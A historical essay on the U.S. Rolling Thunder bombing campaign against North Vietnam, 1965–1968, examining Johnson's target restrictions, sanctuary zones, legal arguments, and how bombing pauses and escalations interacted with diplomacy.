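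The Joint Chiefs sent the decisions to commanders in the Pacific in an execute order. A secret U.S. Air Force history completed in July 1967 summarises the order of 23 November 1965, which covered the two weeks from 26 November. The Chiefs listed the targets, capped planned strike sorties at 1,200, and told commanders to achieve the required damage to each target in one coordinated effort. They barred attacks on North Vietnamese air bases, even when fighters from those bases were attacking American aircraft. Sharp could exceed the sortie limit to destroy missile sites, trucks, trains or naval craft.

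Bad weather could prevent a strike that had been ordered. On each of five days in that period, the Air Force had twenty aircraft ready to attack the Lang Luong highway bridge, and the weather stopped them every time. Many authorisations expired on a fixed date. If the weather had not cleared by then, the White House had to approve the target again.

### One list in January 1967

The January 1967 review of the Joint Chiefs' proposals for Rolling Thunder 53, the next round of bombing, shows how the process worked at the top. Rusk and McNamara agreed on a response, and Walt Rostow presented it to the president with his own advice in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*.

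The two secretaries accepted nine targets, all of them barracks or depots for ammunition and other supplies. They wanted to defer a major ammunition depot near Haiphong because they feared killing many civilians. They also wanted to defer the country's steel plant, its cement plant and six electric power plants until after Tet, the Vietnamese new year, and until Washington saw whether several diplomatic contacts, code-named after flowers, led to anything. The Chiefs also wanted to let the Navy attack coastal shipping as far north as the 20th parallel, but the secretaries kept the limit at the 19th.

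They also recommended that, even in good weather, American aircraft hit no more than three of the new targets in any week, "to avoid the image of an accelerated, intensive, and concerted campaign".

Rostow supported the secretaries' recommendations but suggested changing one word in the standing instruction, which told commanders that strike aircraft "should" avoid flying through the ten-mile prohibited zone around Hanoi. He wanted "will", to reduce the risk of an accident there. He thought the United States should avoid anything that might weaken its negotiating record just then. He also thought Johnson should hear a systematic argument about strategy in the North before attacking any new kind of target, instead of "merely adding a few targets to the existing list". The memorandum ended with four options, and Johnson ticked two, accepting the recommendations and the change of word.

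The planners of 1964 had wanted to hold valuable targets like the steel plant and the power stations hostage. Rostow, however, was concerned with the negotiations and the lack of an agreed strategy, and did not argue that sparing these targets would give Hanoi something to lose. The limit of three a week is even harder to reconcile with a risk strategy, because in January 1967 Johnson's advisers were taking care not to look as though they were speeding up.

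All this care also had a modest result, because bad weather prevented attacks on six of the nine approved targets. Washington authorised them again on 23 February under Rolling Thunder 54.

### The rings around the cities

Standing limits decided many questions before a list was ever written. The largest were geographical. A restricted zone was a ring around Hanoi or Haiphong in which crews could strike a target only with specific approval from Washington. Inside it lay a smaller prohibited zone, where attacks were forbidden except by a special decision. Parks and the U.S. Air Force history give the sizes, in nautical miles:

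| Area | Extent | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi restricted zone | 30 miles from the centre | Specific approval; limited authority to attack again |
| Hanoi prohibited zone | 10 miles from the centre | Special decision, harder to obtain; no authority to attack again |
| Haiphong restricted zone | 10 miles from the centre | As for the Hanoi restricted zone |
| Haiphong prohibited zone | 4 miles from the centre | As for the Hanoi prohibited zone |
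| Chinese border buffer | 30 miles deep from Laos to longitude 106° east, then 25 miles deep to the sea | No attacks without specific approval |

On ordinary missions, crews also had to plan routes at least 20 miles from China. They could enter the restricted areas when chasing an enemy aircraft, but they could not go within 12 miles of the Chinese border.

The border buffer came from Johnson's fear of a war with China, a fear that Mark Clodfelter (2015) traces to his time on the Senate Armed Services Committee during the Korean War. A navigational mistake near the border might have started the war he feared. The same fear kept B-52s away from most of North Vietnam, according to Wayne Thompson's *To Hanoi and Back* (2000). This was a serious military loss, because B-52s could bomb by radar at night and in bad weather, when most fighters could not.

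Parks argues that the rings around the cities were mainly meant to keep civilian deaths as low as possible. Johnson also cared about those deaths because of foreign opinion. He did not want America to look, in Clodfelter's words, like "a Goliath pounding a hapless David". The cities also contained Soviet and Chinese personnel, and foreign ships used the port of Haiphong.

### Airfields, missiles, ports and fuel

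Johnson also refused whole classes of target, and his reasons varied.

After a missile shot down an American aircraft for the first time, on 24 July 1965, Washington banned attacks inside a ten-mile ring around Phuc Yen airfield. Crews could not bomb the airfield until October 1967. McNamara told senators that there had been no point in attacking it earlier, because North Vietnam's fighters had been inactive and had shot down no American aircraft between June 1965 and March 1966. Parks counts four losses to fighters in those months. The rule exasperated American pilots. One described enemy fighters that waited at the end of the runway until the Americans approached, then took off, made a single turn and came out behind the last flight.

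**Missile sites.** American reconnaissance aircraft found the first sites under construction in April 1965. General Westmoreland later recalled that McNaughton had ridiculed a request to bomb them, calling the missiles a political ploy by the Russians to appease Hanoi. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* says the sites around Hanoi and Haiphong were spared because attacks might have killed Soviet or Chinese technicians. After the loss of 24 July, Johnson allowed attacks on sites south of the 20th parallel that were firing at American aircraft. Later, American crews could attack other sites once photographs proved that missiles were there. But North Vietnamese crews often moved their missiles, so a photograph could be out of date before the bombers arrived.

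The harbours were North Vietnam's main link with its suppliers. At a planning conference in January 1966, American commanders estimated that Haiphong and two smaller ports took in 67 per cent of the North's outside support, and Drake puts Haiphong's share of war supplies above 85 per cent. Closing the ports would have endangered foreign ships, many of them Soviet. Washington took incidents involving such ships seriously. In 1967, after American airmen accidentally strafed the Soviet ship *Turkestan* near Haiphong, the Air Force court-martialled them and the commander who had tried to protect them.

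Large fuel stores stood inside the restricted zones around Hanoi and Haiphong. In January 1966, McNamara explained in testimony why such targets had been left alone. He argued that even if the United States destroyed all of North Vietnam's oil, power plants, harbours and dams, the North could still send enough men and equipment to keep some level of war going in the South. If he was right, bombing these targets would have done little to stop the North from supporting the war. The threat of bombing them might still have put some pressure on Hanoi, but that was not his reason for sparing them.

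Crews also needed special permission to attack locks, dams, hydroelectric plants, dikes or fishing boats anywhere in the country. The dikes protected the crowded rice lands of the Red River delta from flooding, and neither the military nor its civilian leaders ever seriously proposed breaching them.

### Effects on pilots and air defences

The missiles had a range of about 17 nautical miles. A missile site just inside Hanoi's prohibited zone, ten miles from the city centre, could hit aircraft about 27 miles from the centre, and American crews had no authority to destroy it. Between the inner and outer rings, crews could attack a site that was preparing to fire, unless it was in a populated area. They could attack a site in a populated area only after it fired.

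The North Vietnamese worked out these rules and took advantage of them. They put guns and missiles in or beside towns and villages, parked supply convoys in residential streets, and set up guns on the dikes. John Colvin, Britain's consul general in Hanoi, noticed that they also stored military supplies near foreign embassies. They did not have to work out every rule themselves, because newspapers printed some of them. In August 1966 the N.Z. Press Association's *Bombs Nearer to Hanoi* described the thirty-mile limit and reported that the Americans had just relaxed it.

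To escape the missiles, American pilots came down from 25,000 feet or more to between 12,000 and 15,000, where they used more fuel and anti-aircraft guns could reach them. Guns caused more than three-quarters of American losses over the North in 1967 and 1968, according to Drake. Sparing the missile sites contributed to these losses, because the missiles helped drive the aircraft into the gunfire.

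Pilots also had to identify targets by sight, so they flew below the clouds and mostly by day, and North Vietnam could move its supplies at night. Narrow approach routes and short target lists made raids easier to predict. In the first year, North Vietnamese missile crews set up ambushes along the paths they expected American aircraft to take.

Pilots had to read the rules of engagement every month and certify that they understood them, but the rules changed often and differed between North Vietnam, South Vietnam and Laos. Breaking them could end a pilot's career. Drake describes a pilot who came under fire from guns near an unfinished missile site and bombed the site. His superiors grounded him and began court-martial proceedings, but he was shot down and killed before they could try him.

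### Did Johnson pick every target?

Popular accounts say Johnson ran the bombing himself, and other evidence broadly supports this. Thompson, writing as an Air Force historian, judges that no earlier president had involved himself so deeply in the details of targets and tactics. HistoryNet, a popular history site, reports that the White House dictated exactly what to hit and which flight paths to take. It quotes Johnson as boasting, "They can't hit an outhouse without my permission!", but Drake gives the boast in different words, so the exact quotation is doubtful. The first target, the depot at Xom Bang, was a careful political choice that Air Force Magazine (2015) described as "important enough but not too important".

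American aircraft flew 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, by Parks's count, but only about 1,000 went to the 22 fixed targets that the White House had authorised. Nearly all the rest were armed reconnaissance. Commanders had divided North Vietnam into six numbered areas called route packages, and two-thirds of the strikes fell in the two southernmost, far from Hanoi.

Admiral Sharp's basic order of 1 April 1966, reproduced at length in the U.S. Air Force history, shows what the commanders could decide for themselves. Westmoreland's headquarters was responsible for the area just north of the border between the two Vietnams, the Navy for the coast, and the Air Force for the north-west and the railway from Hanoi to China. Within these areas, commanders chose which roads, truck parks and storage sites to attack. They could use whichever conventional bombs suited the target, spread a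 dangerous raid over several days, and judge how much damage was worth the risk. They could also hit listed targets again if they were in the open area.

Washington still set the boundaries and the number of sorties. From March 1966 the Joint Chiefs allowed 8,100 attack sorties a month, about 5,100 for North Vietnam and the rest for Laos. The North Vietnam allotment was roughly double the rate they had permitted in November. Commanders could spread the sorties over the month as they liked, but they could not carry unused ones into the next. Johnson took an interest even in these totals. According to notes published by the Office of the Historian, Wheeler proposed at a January 1966 meeting to restart the bombing with 500 sorties against the infiltration routes. Johnson asked whether it was desirable to go in so heavily, and McNamara recommended fewer.

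The White House loosened its control over time. At first it approved targets a week at a time, then two weeks at a time, and by the spring of 1966 commanders were working within monthly allowances. It also opened more of the country to armed reconnaissance. The press report of August 1966 described pilots attacking vehicles within five miles of Hanoi, but the instruction that Rostow quoted the following January required strike aircraft to stay ten miles away. Either the report was mistaken or Washington had tightened the rules again.

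Some of the restrictions came from the armed services. Johnson's government told commanders to avoid targets in populated areas, and subordinate commanders, fearing the consequences of any incident, turned this into a ban. Officers at each level could make the rules stricter but not relax them. One fighter pilot complained that leaders in Washington had made the rules to protect themselves from blame, and that each commander below them had added a few more for the same reason.

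Johnson decided whether American aircraft could attack the ports, the power stations, the main airfields and the capital. He therefore made most of the decisions that mattered to the strategy, even though he did not choose most of the targets the aircraft bombed.

### What the law required

Johnson's officials often defended the limits as a way to protect civilians, and many American officers came to believe that international law required these limits. Parks found that, of the restrictions he examined, only the ban on attacking coastal fishing boats had much basis in the law of war. The Defense Department's general counsel had reviewed the 94-target list before the campaign and judged it lawful. Parks found no sign that McNamara or the White House sought legal advice after that review on how to conduct the bombing.

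Parks's central point is that Washington set a stricter limit on civilian casualties than the law required. The law prohibited attacks on civilians as such and methods of attack that caused excessive civilian casualties. Washington at first sought to minimise civilian casualties, then moved towards approving only targets where they would be very few. If destroying a large depot would badly disrupt the enemy's supplies but would probably kill twenty people living nearby, the law as Parks describes it might well permit the attack, while under Johnson's standard that estimate could be enough to refuse it. Parks adds that the legal test applied to a campaign as a whole, whereas Washington judged each target separately.

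Parks also thought the casualty estimates shown to officials at the lunches counted the wrong people. They included workers inside military targets, who in his view accepted the risks, and civilians who moved military supplies, repaired supply routes or fired at aircraft, whom he considered participants in the fighting. He argued that a defender who placed guns among houses was responsible for the deaths that followed. A hospital could also lose its protection if soldiers used it as a gun position, he argued, but the attacker first had to give a warning and a reasonable time to comply. Parks faulted the White House for never issuing such a warning or publishing photographs of the guns.

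Parks acknowledged that few treaty rules dealt with air warfare and that experts had written little about it. The law was therefore unsettled and left a good deal to judgement, including his own broad view of who counted as taking part in the war. His argument is stronger against the claim that the law compelled Johnson to hold back than against Johnson's political reasons for doing so, since a lawful raid could still have killed Soviet technicians or alarmed China.

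Parks went further and claimed that if the White House had taken legal advice, Rolling Thunder "undoubtedly would have concluded in a manner favorable to the United States". His legal analysis does not support that claim, because destroying a lawful target may not change the enemy's mind. Drake thought the rules were wasteful and deadly for American crews, but he concluded that they were not the only cause of the failure and that lifting them would not have guaranteed success.

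Late in the campaign, Johnson moved closer to the legal standard. In October 1966 the Joint Chiefs had asked him to keep only the minimum constraints needed to avoid indiscriminate killing. In December 1967 he wrote that he wanted to strike the remaining targets of real military value if they "would not involve excessive civilian casualties". Bad weather and a large communist offensive in the South then intervened. On 4 March 1968 Harold Brown, the secretary of the Air Force, proposed bombing military targets with less concern for the civilians around them. Later that month, Johnson stopped all bombing north of the 19th parallel.

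## How did the target list widen, and what was each step meant to say?

The first Rolling Thunder mission hit a depot in the far south of North Vietnam in March 1965. American aircraft did not bomb the power station a mile from the centre of Hanoi until 26 months later. Some of the steps in between warned Hanoi of worse to come, as the planners had intended. Johnson took others to satisfy the Joint Chiefs, Congress or the public, and bad weather often delayed a raid for weeks after the decision to launch it.

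### The steps in order

The table lists the main changes, mostly from the chronology in the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*. The third column gives the purpose officials stated at the time, in public or in their own papers. The last column gives what North Vietnam did next, which was not always a response to the bombing.

| Date | New area or target type | Stated purpose | What North Vietnam did next |
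|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March 1965 | Depots, barracks and a naval base in the southern panhandle, the narrow strip above the border | To bring about a settlement on favourable terms | Kept sending men south; issued its four points in April |
| April to July 1965 | Bridges, ferries and railways; northern limit moved from the 19th parallel to the 20th, then half a degree further | To cut the flow of men and supplies | Rejected the May pause; built missile sites with Soviet help |
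| August to December 1965 | Routes north and west of Hanoi, up to the Chinese border strip; a large power plant near Haiphong | To cut supplies while warning of worse | Sent more units south; turned down American terms during the 37-day pause |
| 29 June 1966 | Fuel stores at Hanoi and Haiphong | To starve the supply system of fuel | Dispersed its fuel; asked its allies for more aid |
| 2–14 December 1966 | Transport and supply targets on the edge of Hanoi | To disrupt transport and supply | Dropped a plan for talks in Warsaw; publicised civilian damage |
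| February to May 1967 | Mines in rivers and coastal waters; the steel works; power plants in Haiphong and Hanoi; airfields | To put more pressure on Ho Chi Minh | Insisted that the bombing stop unconditionally before any talks |
| August to November 1967 | Hanoi's main bridge; the docks at Cam Pha; a Haiphong shipyard; Phuc Yen and Bac Mai airfields | To obstruct imports and weaken air defences | Rejected an offer to stop the bombing in return for talks; attacked the South's cities at Tet |
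| 31 March 1968 | Bombing ended north of the 20th parallel, and soon north of the 19th | To invite talks | Agreed to make contact on 3 April |
| 1 November 1968 | Bombing ended throughout the North | To open serious negotiations | Joined wider talks in Paris that included Saigon |

The bombing also grew heavier. These are the figures that historians usually quote for the first three years, with an estimate for the last:

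| Year | Attack sorties | Tons of bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 (ten months) | 25,000 | 63,000 |
| 1966 | 79,000 | 136,000 |
| 1967 | 108,000 | 226,000 |
| 1968 (ten months) | about 94,000 | about 218,000 |

The 1968 row is the campaign totals, about 306,000 sorties and 643,000 tons, minus the other years. Using the higher total of 864,000 tons would make the 1968 tonnage almost twice that of 1967, which is hard to believe because Johnson closed most of the country to bombing that year. The Pentagon Papers give 55,000 sorties of all kinds for 1965, nearly half of them attacks, which agrees with the first row. Parks's figure of 106,000 for 1966 probably includes some flights that were not attacks.

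American aircraft flew about three and a half times as many attack sorties per month in 1967 as in 1965, but the range of sensitive targets they struck grew much more slowly. By the end of 1965, the Joint Chiefs' list had grown from 94 targets to 236, and Washington was still approving only a few new ones a week. A CIA report estimated that the sanctuaries protected almost 80 per cent of North Vietnam's modern industry. Thompson notes that even the airfields were still largely undamaged after eighteen months. Hanoi saw many more bombs falling on roads and bridges, but for a long time it had little direct evidence that the Americans would attack what it was supposed to fear losing.

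### The first messages

The opening strikes had to frighten Hanoi without alarming China. On 24 February 1965, a week before the first mission, American diplomats in Warsaw assured the Chinese that the United States had no aggressive intentions towards North Vietnam. If China passed this on, Hanoi would have learned before the bombing began that the threat was limited.

According to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, Taylor also complained on 8 March that the long gaps between raids, their light weight and the fuss about diplomacy were weakening the signal to North Vietnam. Bad weather then delayed the second mission until 14 March. Taylor wrote that Washington was worrying too much about which targets to choose, since any target would do if the attacks kept their momentum. Johnson approved a more regular programme on 15 March.

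In a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April, Johnson added an inducement. He said he was ready for talks without preconditions and offered a billion dollars to develop South-East Asia, with North Vietnam free to take part. Pham Van Dong dismissed the offer as a carrot to make up for the stick.

Interdiction, the official purpose since April, was easier to defend in public than an attempt to frighten a government, but it made the threat less clear. If the Americans were bombing bridges to stop trucks, Hanoi had less reason to think its factories would be next. Even people in Washington had trouble interpreting the pattern. In August Senator Howard Cannon asked McNamara whether recent attacks on power stations meant the policy had changed. McNamara answered that only one or two per cent of that week's sorties against fixed targets were going to a power plant, and almost all the rest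 to depots and barracks.

### Five days in May

Bombing pauses were usually meant to invite talks or show willingness to talk, but they were also part of the pressure. In July 1965 McNaughton described Rolling Thunder, "incl. Pause", as a "ratchet" in a note pencilled in the margin of a draft. The Pentagon Papers compare this to the device that raises a tennis net, letting it slacken a little between tightening turns. If Hanoi refused to respond to a pause, Washington would find it easier to justify heavier bombing.

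Johnson had already used a pause this way in May. He did not expect Hanoi to respond, but he was under growing pressure to stop the bombing. Students had picketed his ranch, academics were planning a large protest meeting in Washington for 15 May, and the Canadian prime minister and the UN secretary-general had called for a halt. His new CIA director, William Raborn, had advised that a pause could test communist intentions and exploit differences between Moscow, Beijing and Hanoi. A Soviet missile site near Hanoi was also nearly finished, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb it. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* suggests Johnson may have wanted to give Hanoi a quiet chance to back down first.

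Johnson told Taylor on 10 May that he wanted to clear a path "either toward restoration of peace or toward increased military action", depending on how the communists reacted. He planned to use the Buddha's birthday as cover for the first days of a bombing halt, but Phan Huy Quat, the South Vietnamese premier, objected to any link with the festival. Taylor feared that Quat and his colleagues would become uneasy if the halt lasted more than five days. Only three Americans in Saigon knew its purpose. Commanders were told in their orders that the aircraft were standing down to observe how North Vietnam's road and rail traffic changed.

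Washington also tried to deliver its message in secret. The bombing stopped on 13 May, and the American ambassador in Moscow, Foy Kohler, tried to give the North Vietnamese ambassador a note explaining why. The ambassador refused to see him, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry refused to pass the note on. Kohler then sent it to the North Vietnamese embassy, which returned it, apparently unopened. Hanoi still learned its contents through other channels. In the note, Washington demanded an end to attacks in South Vietnam and warned that it would be watching for signs of a reduction.

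Hanoi denounced the pause as "a worn out trick of deceit and threat". The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the note insulting. American aircraft resumed bombing on 18 May. A few hours later Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, seemed to suggest that Hanoi's four points were not preconditions for talks, but later exchanges never established what he meant.

Five days was very little time for North Vietnam's leaders to agree on an answer, let alone consult the Viet Cong and two allies who were quarrelling with each other, so Johnson learned little about Hanoi from its failure to meet the American terms. Those terms were so demanding that a longer pause might have received the same reply.

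### The thirty-seven-day pause

The next pause lasted from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966, and Johnson's advisers argued about it for months beforehand. In July, McNamara had suggested a halt of six to eight weeks, and by the end of November he was proposing three or four weeks. He wanted to prepare the public for a larger war and give North Vietnam "a face-saving chance to stop the aggression".

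Supporters of a pause thought it would remove a psychological barrier to talks and let the Soviet Union urge moderation on Hanoi. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, had told McGeorge Bundy that his government would make a real effort, though he could not promise a result. A pause might also reduce the risk of a Soviet reaction when the bombing resumed. William Bundy added in a paper that resuming after a pause might hurt North Vietnam's population more than steady bombing, and that resuming alongside new troop deployments would remove doubts about American determination.

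Rusk initially opposed a bombing pause. He thought Hanoi had shown no interest in a settlement, so Washington would give up a bargaining card for nothing. North Vietnam could hold out the prospect of talks indefinitely, making it difficult for the Americans to start bombing again. The halt might also damage the government in Saigon. Bundy's paper warned that Hanoi might think the Americans were giving in to protesters, and that even successful talks would be awkward because Washington and Saigon had not agreed on what they wanted. McNaughton replied that the bargaining card could be played any number of times.

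Deciding what Hanoi would have to do was harder. On 3 December McNaughton listed four conditions for keeping the bombing stopped, and they were hardly less demanding than the terms Washington had set in February.

McNaughton saw that a pause with these terms had two incompatible purposes, persuading Hanoi and winning over public opinion. To persuade Hanoi, Washington would have to spell out what would prevent the bombing from resuming. But he admitted that the terms amounted to "capitulation by a Communist force which is far from beaten", and stating them openly would invite ridicule. He recommended keeping them vague for the sake of public opinion, knowing that this would make Hanoi less likely to accept.

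Rusk changed his mind by 6 December. Johnson did not decide until shortly before the pause began, and he never fixed how long it would last. On 28 December Rusk told Henry Cabot Lodge, who had replaced Taylor as ambassador in Saigon, that the president was thinking of extending the pause by only several days. Rusk did not expect a significant response from Hanoi and gave mainly diplomatic and domestic reasons. He cited a poll in which 59 per cent of Americans favoured a pause and 61 per cent favoured heavier bombing if it failed. Johnson was about to ask the public for many more troops and a much larger defence budget, and he needed to show he had tried everything else.

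The commanders wanted the bombing resumed almost immediately. Westmoreland called its resumption "essential" on 27 December, and Admiral Sharp complained that American forces should not have to fight "with one arm tied behind their backs". In January the Joint Chiefs asked for a sharp blow followed by steadily increasing pressure, including mining the ports. William Bundy wanted to resume at a low level so that the pause would not look like a cover for escalation. George Ball opposed resuming at all because he feared war with China.

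McNaughton favoured faster escalation, but in a paper of 18 January he explained why no bombing programme could do everything Washington wanted. Persuading Hanoi required occasional painful attacks with long gaps between them, so that its leaders always feared the next one and could make concessions while no bombs were falling, whereas interdicting supplies required heavy, continuous bombing. He also thought the attacks should have a military justification, to avoid charges of blackmail, although this would partly disguise the threat.

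Johnson resumed the bombing on 31 January without hitting any spectacular targets. In effect, Washington had told Hanoi to end its part in the war or suffer worse attacks. Hanoi refused, but the bombing that followed was roughly the same as before. McNamara planned to raise attack sorties gradually from about 3,000 a month to 4,000, but the fuel stores that the Joint Chiefs most wanted to hit stayed off limits for another five months.

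### The fuel stores

The Joint Chiefs proposed a systematic attack on North Vietnam's fuel in November 1965. McNamara recommended hitting seven of the nine sites on their list in late March 1966, but Johnson deferred the attack because of political turmoil in South Vietnam. He approved it at the end of May. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, urged him to reconsider, and Rusk asked him to wait until a Canadian envoy, Chester Ronning, had been to Hanoi.

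Ronning returned on 18 June without any sign that North Vietnam wanted talks. The Joint Chiefs ordered the strikes for 24 June, and bad weather delayed them by a day. Washington then cancelled them because of a press leak but reinstated the order on 28 June. American aircraft bombed the fuel the next day.

Johnson had decided on the raids before Ronning's visit and delayed them for the envoy. But North Vietnam's leaders had no reliable way to tell a postponed raid from a new threat, so the attack could easily have looked to them like punishment for what they had told Ronning eleven days earlier.

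The attack was still a major step because it showed that Johnson would bomb a target that he had spared for more than a year and that was close to the two main cities. According to an intelligence estimate in August, North Vietnam used the attack to extract more aid from China and the Soviet Union.

### Marigold

The bombing and the diplomacy conflicted most seriously in December 1966. Since the summer, Janusz Lewandowski, the Polish member of the commission supervising the Geneva Accords, and Giovanni D'Orlandi, the Italian ambassador in Saigon, had been helping Lodge explore a settlement. Washington called the contact Marigold. Lewandowski visited Hanoi in November and spoke to Pham Van Dong. On 1 December he gave Lodge a ten-point summary of the American position as he understood it. He said direct talks could follow if the Americans confirmed it to the North Vietnamese ambassador in Warsaw.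 Washington agreed to the meeting but warned that some points were open to important differences of interpretation.

American aircraft bombed targets on the edge of Hanoi on 2 and 4 December. Johnson had approved the targets in November, but bad weather delayed the raids. Very few officials knew about Marigold, so the people carrying out the strikes had no reason to postpone them. The raids also came after Johnson had accepted McNamara's advice in November to stabilise the air war.

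Adam Rapacki, the Polish foreign minister, warned the American ambassador in Warsaw that the raids were endangering the talks. Several advisers, including McNamara, urged Johnson to suspend the remaining attacks around Hanoi, but he refused. He wrote in his memoirs that he was convinced the North Vietnamese had not been ready to talk. On 13 and 14 December the bombers returned in greater force, and Poland told the Americans that the contact was over.

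North Vietnam reported extensive damage to civilian areas. Harrison Salisbury of The New York Times reached Hanoi shortly before Christmas and described some of the damage to American readers. On 23 December Washington responded to the international criticism by setting up the ten-mile prohibited zone around the city. This is why the rules were tighter in January than press reports had suggested the previous August. The Americans also presented this restraint to the Poles as a gesture that might revive the talks, but Hanoi did not take it up.

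Historians disagree about how much the raids damaged the prospects for peace. James Hershberg, in *Marigold* (2012), argues that they helped destroy a real opportunity for direct talks. He found evidence that the North Vietnamese embassy in Warsaw was ready to receive the American ambassador on 6 December, but the ambassador did not come because he was waiting for the Poles to arrange the meeting. Pierre Asselin, in *We Don’t Want a Munich*, which draws on Vietnamese and European records, finds no "lost chance" for peace between 1965 and 1968, because Hanoi did not want a compromise. Both historians could be right, since talks might have begun in Warsaw and produced nothing.

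The effect on the American message is clearer. Hanoi could not know that the first raids came from a list approved a month earlier. Bombs fell beside its capital the week its diplomats expected talks, so Johnson appeared to be trying to force better terms. By 13 December it was harder to dismiss this as a misunderstanding, because Johnson had received a warning and let the attacks continue.

### Power, steel and another failed contact

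A diplomatic failure led more directly to the next escalation. On 8 February 1967 both sides began a truce for Tet, and Johnson wrote to Ho Chi Minh. He offered to stop the bombing and stop adding troops once he was sure that infiltration "has stopped". In London, Harold Wilson and Alexei Kosygin were trying to arrange talks before the truce ended. Wilson gave Kosygin an American proposal under which the bombing would end first and the other steps would follow. Washington then replaced it with a version closer to Johnson's letter, which embarrassed Wilson and left Kosygin with two different offers.

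Johnson extended the pause from four days to six. According to the second volume of the Pentagon Papers' *The Air War in North Vietnam*, he then resumed the bombing because of North Vietnam's huge effort to move supplies during the truce. The Joint Chiefs had predicted this effort, pointing out that North Vietnam had used earlier truces the same way. On 15 February Ho rejected the American conditions and repeated that the bombing had to stop before any talks.

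A week later Johnson approved mining rivers and coastal waters, though not the deep-water port of Haiphong, and attacking the Thai Nguyen iron and steel works. William Bundy assured South Vietnam's head of state, Nguyen Van Thieu, that Johnson believed Ho would need more pressure before he changed his position. This was much closer to the original plan for graduated pressure than most of the earlier steps, because the Americans had responded to Hanoi's refusal of an offer by promptly moving against one of its prized industrial plants.

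After that, the message became less clear again. American aircraft hit the steel works on 10 March, but weather repeatedly delayed raids on Haiphong's two power plants until 20 April. Johnson approved a strike on the Hanoi power station on 16 May, during an argument over whether to cut back the bombing. Aircraft hit the plant on 19 May, the same day McNamara gave Johnson a memorandum recommending that he confine the bombing to south of the 20th parallel.

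According to the Pentagon Papers, Johnson was taking a middle course between officers who wanted a much larger campaign and civilians who wanted less bombing or none. He escalated gradually in the spring and levelled off in the summer. This "pleased no one", and Hanoi would have had difficulty telling whether a new target marked the start of a larger campaign or a concession to the Joint Chiefs.

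Domestic politics influenced the target list more openly in August. On 9 August, Senator John Stennis, a supporter of heavier bombing, opened hearings at which military leaders would criticise Johnson's restrictions. That day, Johnson added sixteen fixed targets, six within ten miles of Hanoi. Aircraft attacked Hanoi's main bridge, the Paul Doumer, on 11 and 12 August.

Johnson was also pursuing a new contact, code-named Pennsylvania. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was working through two Frenchmen, Herbert Marcovich and Raymond Aubrac, who had visited Hanoi in July. Aubrac was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh. Washington authorised an offer to stop the bombing if this would lead promptly to productive discussions. The Americans would assume North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt, a softer condition than the one in Johnson's February letter.

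On 19 August Washington ordered Sharp to suspend attacks within ten miles of Hanoi from 24 August to 4 September, so that the two Frenchmen could return safely. Before the suspension began, clearer weather let American aircraft carry out a backlog of strikes. On 20 August they flew 209 sorties over North Vietnam, a record at that point in the war. Hanoi refused the Frenchmen visas, and in September it called the American offer an ultimatum that followed an escalation of the bombing.

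Washington extended the ban around Hanoi, but on 10 September American aircraft attacked the docks at Cam Pha for the first time. Johnson made much the same offer publicly in San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September, and North Vietnam's foreign minister rejected it in October. A few days later, Washington lifted its ban on bombing Phuc Yen airfield. The August raids gave Hanoi a reason to distrust the private offer, but they do not fully explain why it also refused the public one.

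### The cutback and the halt

At the end of January 1968, Viet Cong and North Vietnamese troops attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. They suffered heavy losses, but the scale of the attack shocked Americans, whose leaders had been telling them the war was going well. Westmoreland and Wheeler asked for about 200,000 more men. Johnson referred the request to Clark Clifford, who replaced McNamara as secretary of defense on 1 March.

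In Clifford's group, Wheeler insisted on escalating the bombing, while the civilians in Clifford's department wanted to keep it at its current level. When Clifford sent Johnson the group's paper on 4 March, he apparently also suggested stopping the bombing north of the 20th parallel. The next day Rusk produced a draft announcement for such a halt. According to an attached explanation, which did not predict negotiations, the timing was good because bad weather was about to limit bombing over much of the North anyway. Johnson could therefore make a conspicuous concession while giving up relatively little militarily.

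In March, Eugene McCarthy, who opposed the war, came close to beating Johnson in the New Hampshire primary, and Robert Kennedy entered the race. A group of former senior officials advised Johnson not to escalate and to try harder to start talks. In a televised speech on 31 March, Johnson announced that he was stopping the bombing over most of North Vietnam and withdrawing from the presidential election.

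The day before this American gesture, the State Department had told its ambassadors that a favourable reply was unlikely. Three days after the gesture, North Vietnam agreed to make contact with the Americans, though only to discuss an unconditional end to the bombing. No earlier American gesture had brought a public agreement to meet.

The partial bombing halt of March 1968 was easier to understand than the earlier steps because Johnson announced it in person, it covered most of North Vietnam, it had no time limit, and he said in the same speech that he would not run for re-election. But this clarity may not have been the main reason Hanoi responded. In January 1967 the CIA had predicted that North Vietnam would treat a cutback of the bombing to the southern panhandle as a clear victory and a sign that the Americans were tiring of the war. By March 1968 Hanoi also had its losses at Tet to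 consider.

Johnson weakened even this message by not naming the 20th parallel in his speech. When American aircraft bombed near Thanh Hoa, just south of it, critics accused him of misleading the public about how far north the bombing would still go. Washington soon moved the limit to the 19th parallel. Bombing within the smaller area remained intense. If the campaign totals are right, American aircraft flew about as many attack sorties a month over the North in 1968 as in 1967, so the cutback mainly changed where they bombed.

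The two sides met in Paris in May and made little progress for months. North Vietnam wanted a complete halt to the bombing, while the Americans wanted Saigon included in the talks and some military restraint in return. By late October they had reached an understanding that Hanoi would accept South Vietnamese participation, respect the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams and refrain from attacking major cities. On 31 October, five days before the presidential election, Johnson announced that all bombing of the North would end the next day. The U.S. Air Force's *1965*, a short official account, dates serious negotiations from January 1969.

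### Could Washington have controlled the signals?

In *When Governments Collide* (1980), the political scientist Wallace Thies argued that Johnson's advisers believed they could coordinate words, raids and pauses so that Hanoi would receive a precise message and adjust its policy. They were treating each government as if it were one person making calculations.

In practice, Thies argued, officials in Washington wanted different things from the same action, and large organisations carried it out according to their own routines. Officials in Hanoi also had different views and responsibilities, and they had to interpret each raid alongside everything else the Americans were doing, including sending troops to the South, bombing Laos and making speeches about peace. Johnson could decide roughly how much force to use, but he could not expect small changes in it to have small, predictable effects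 on decisions in Hanoi.

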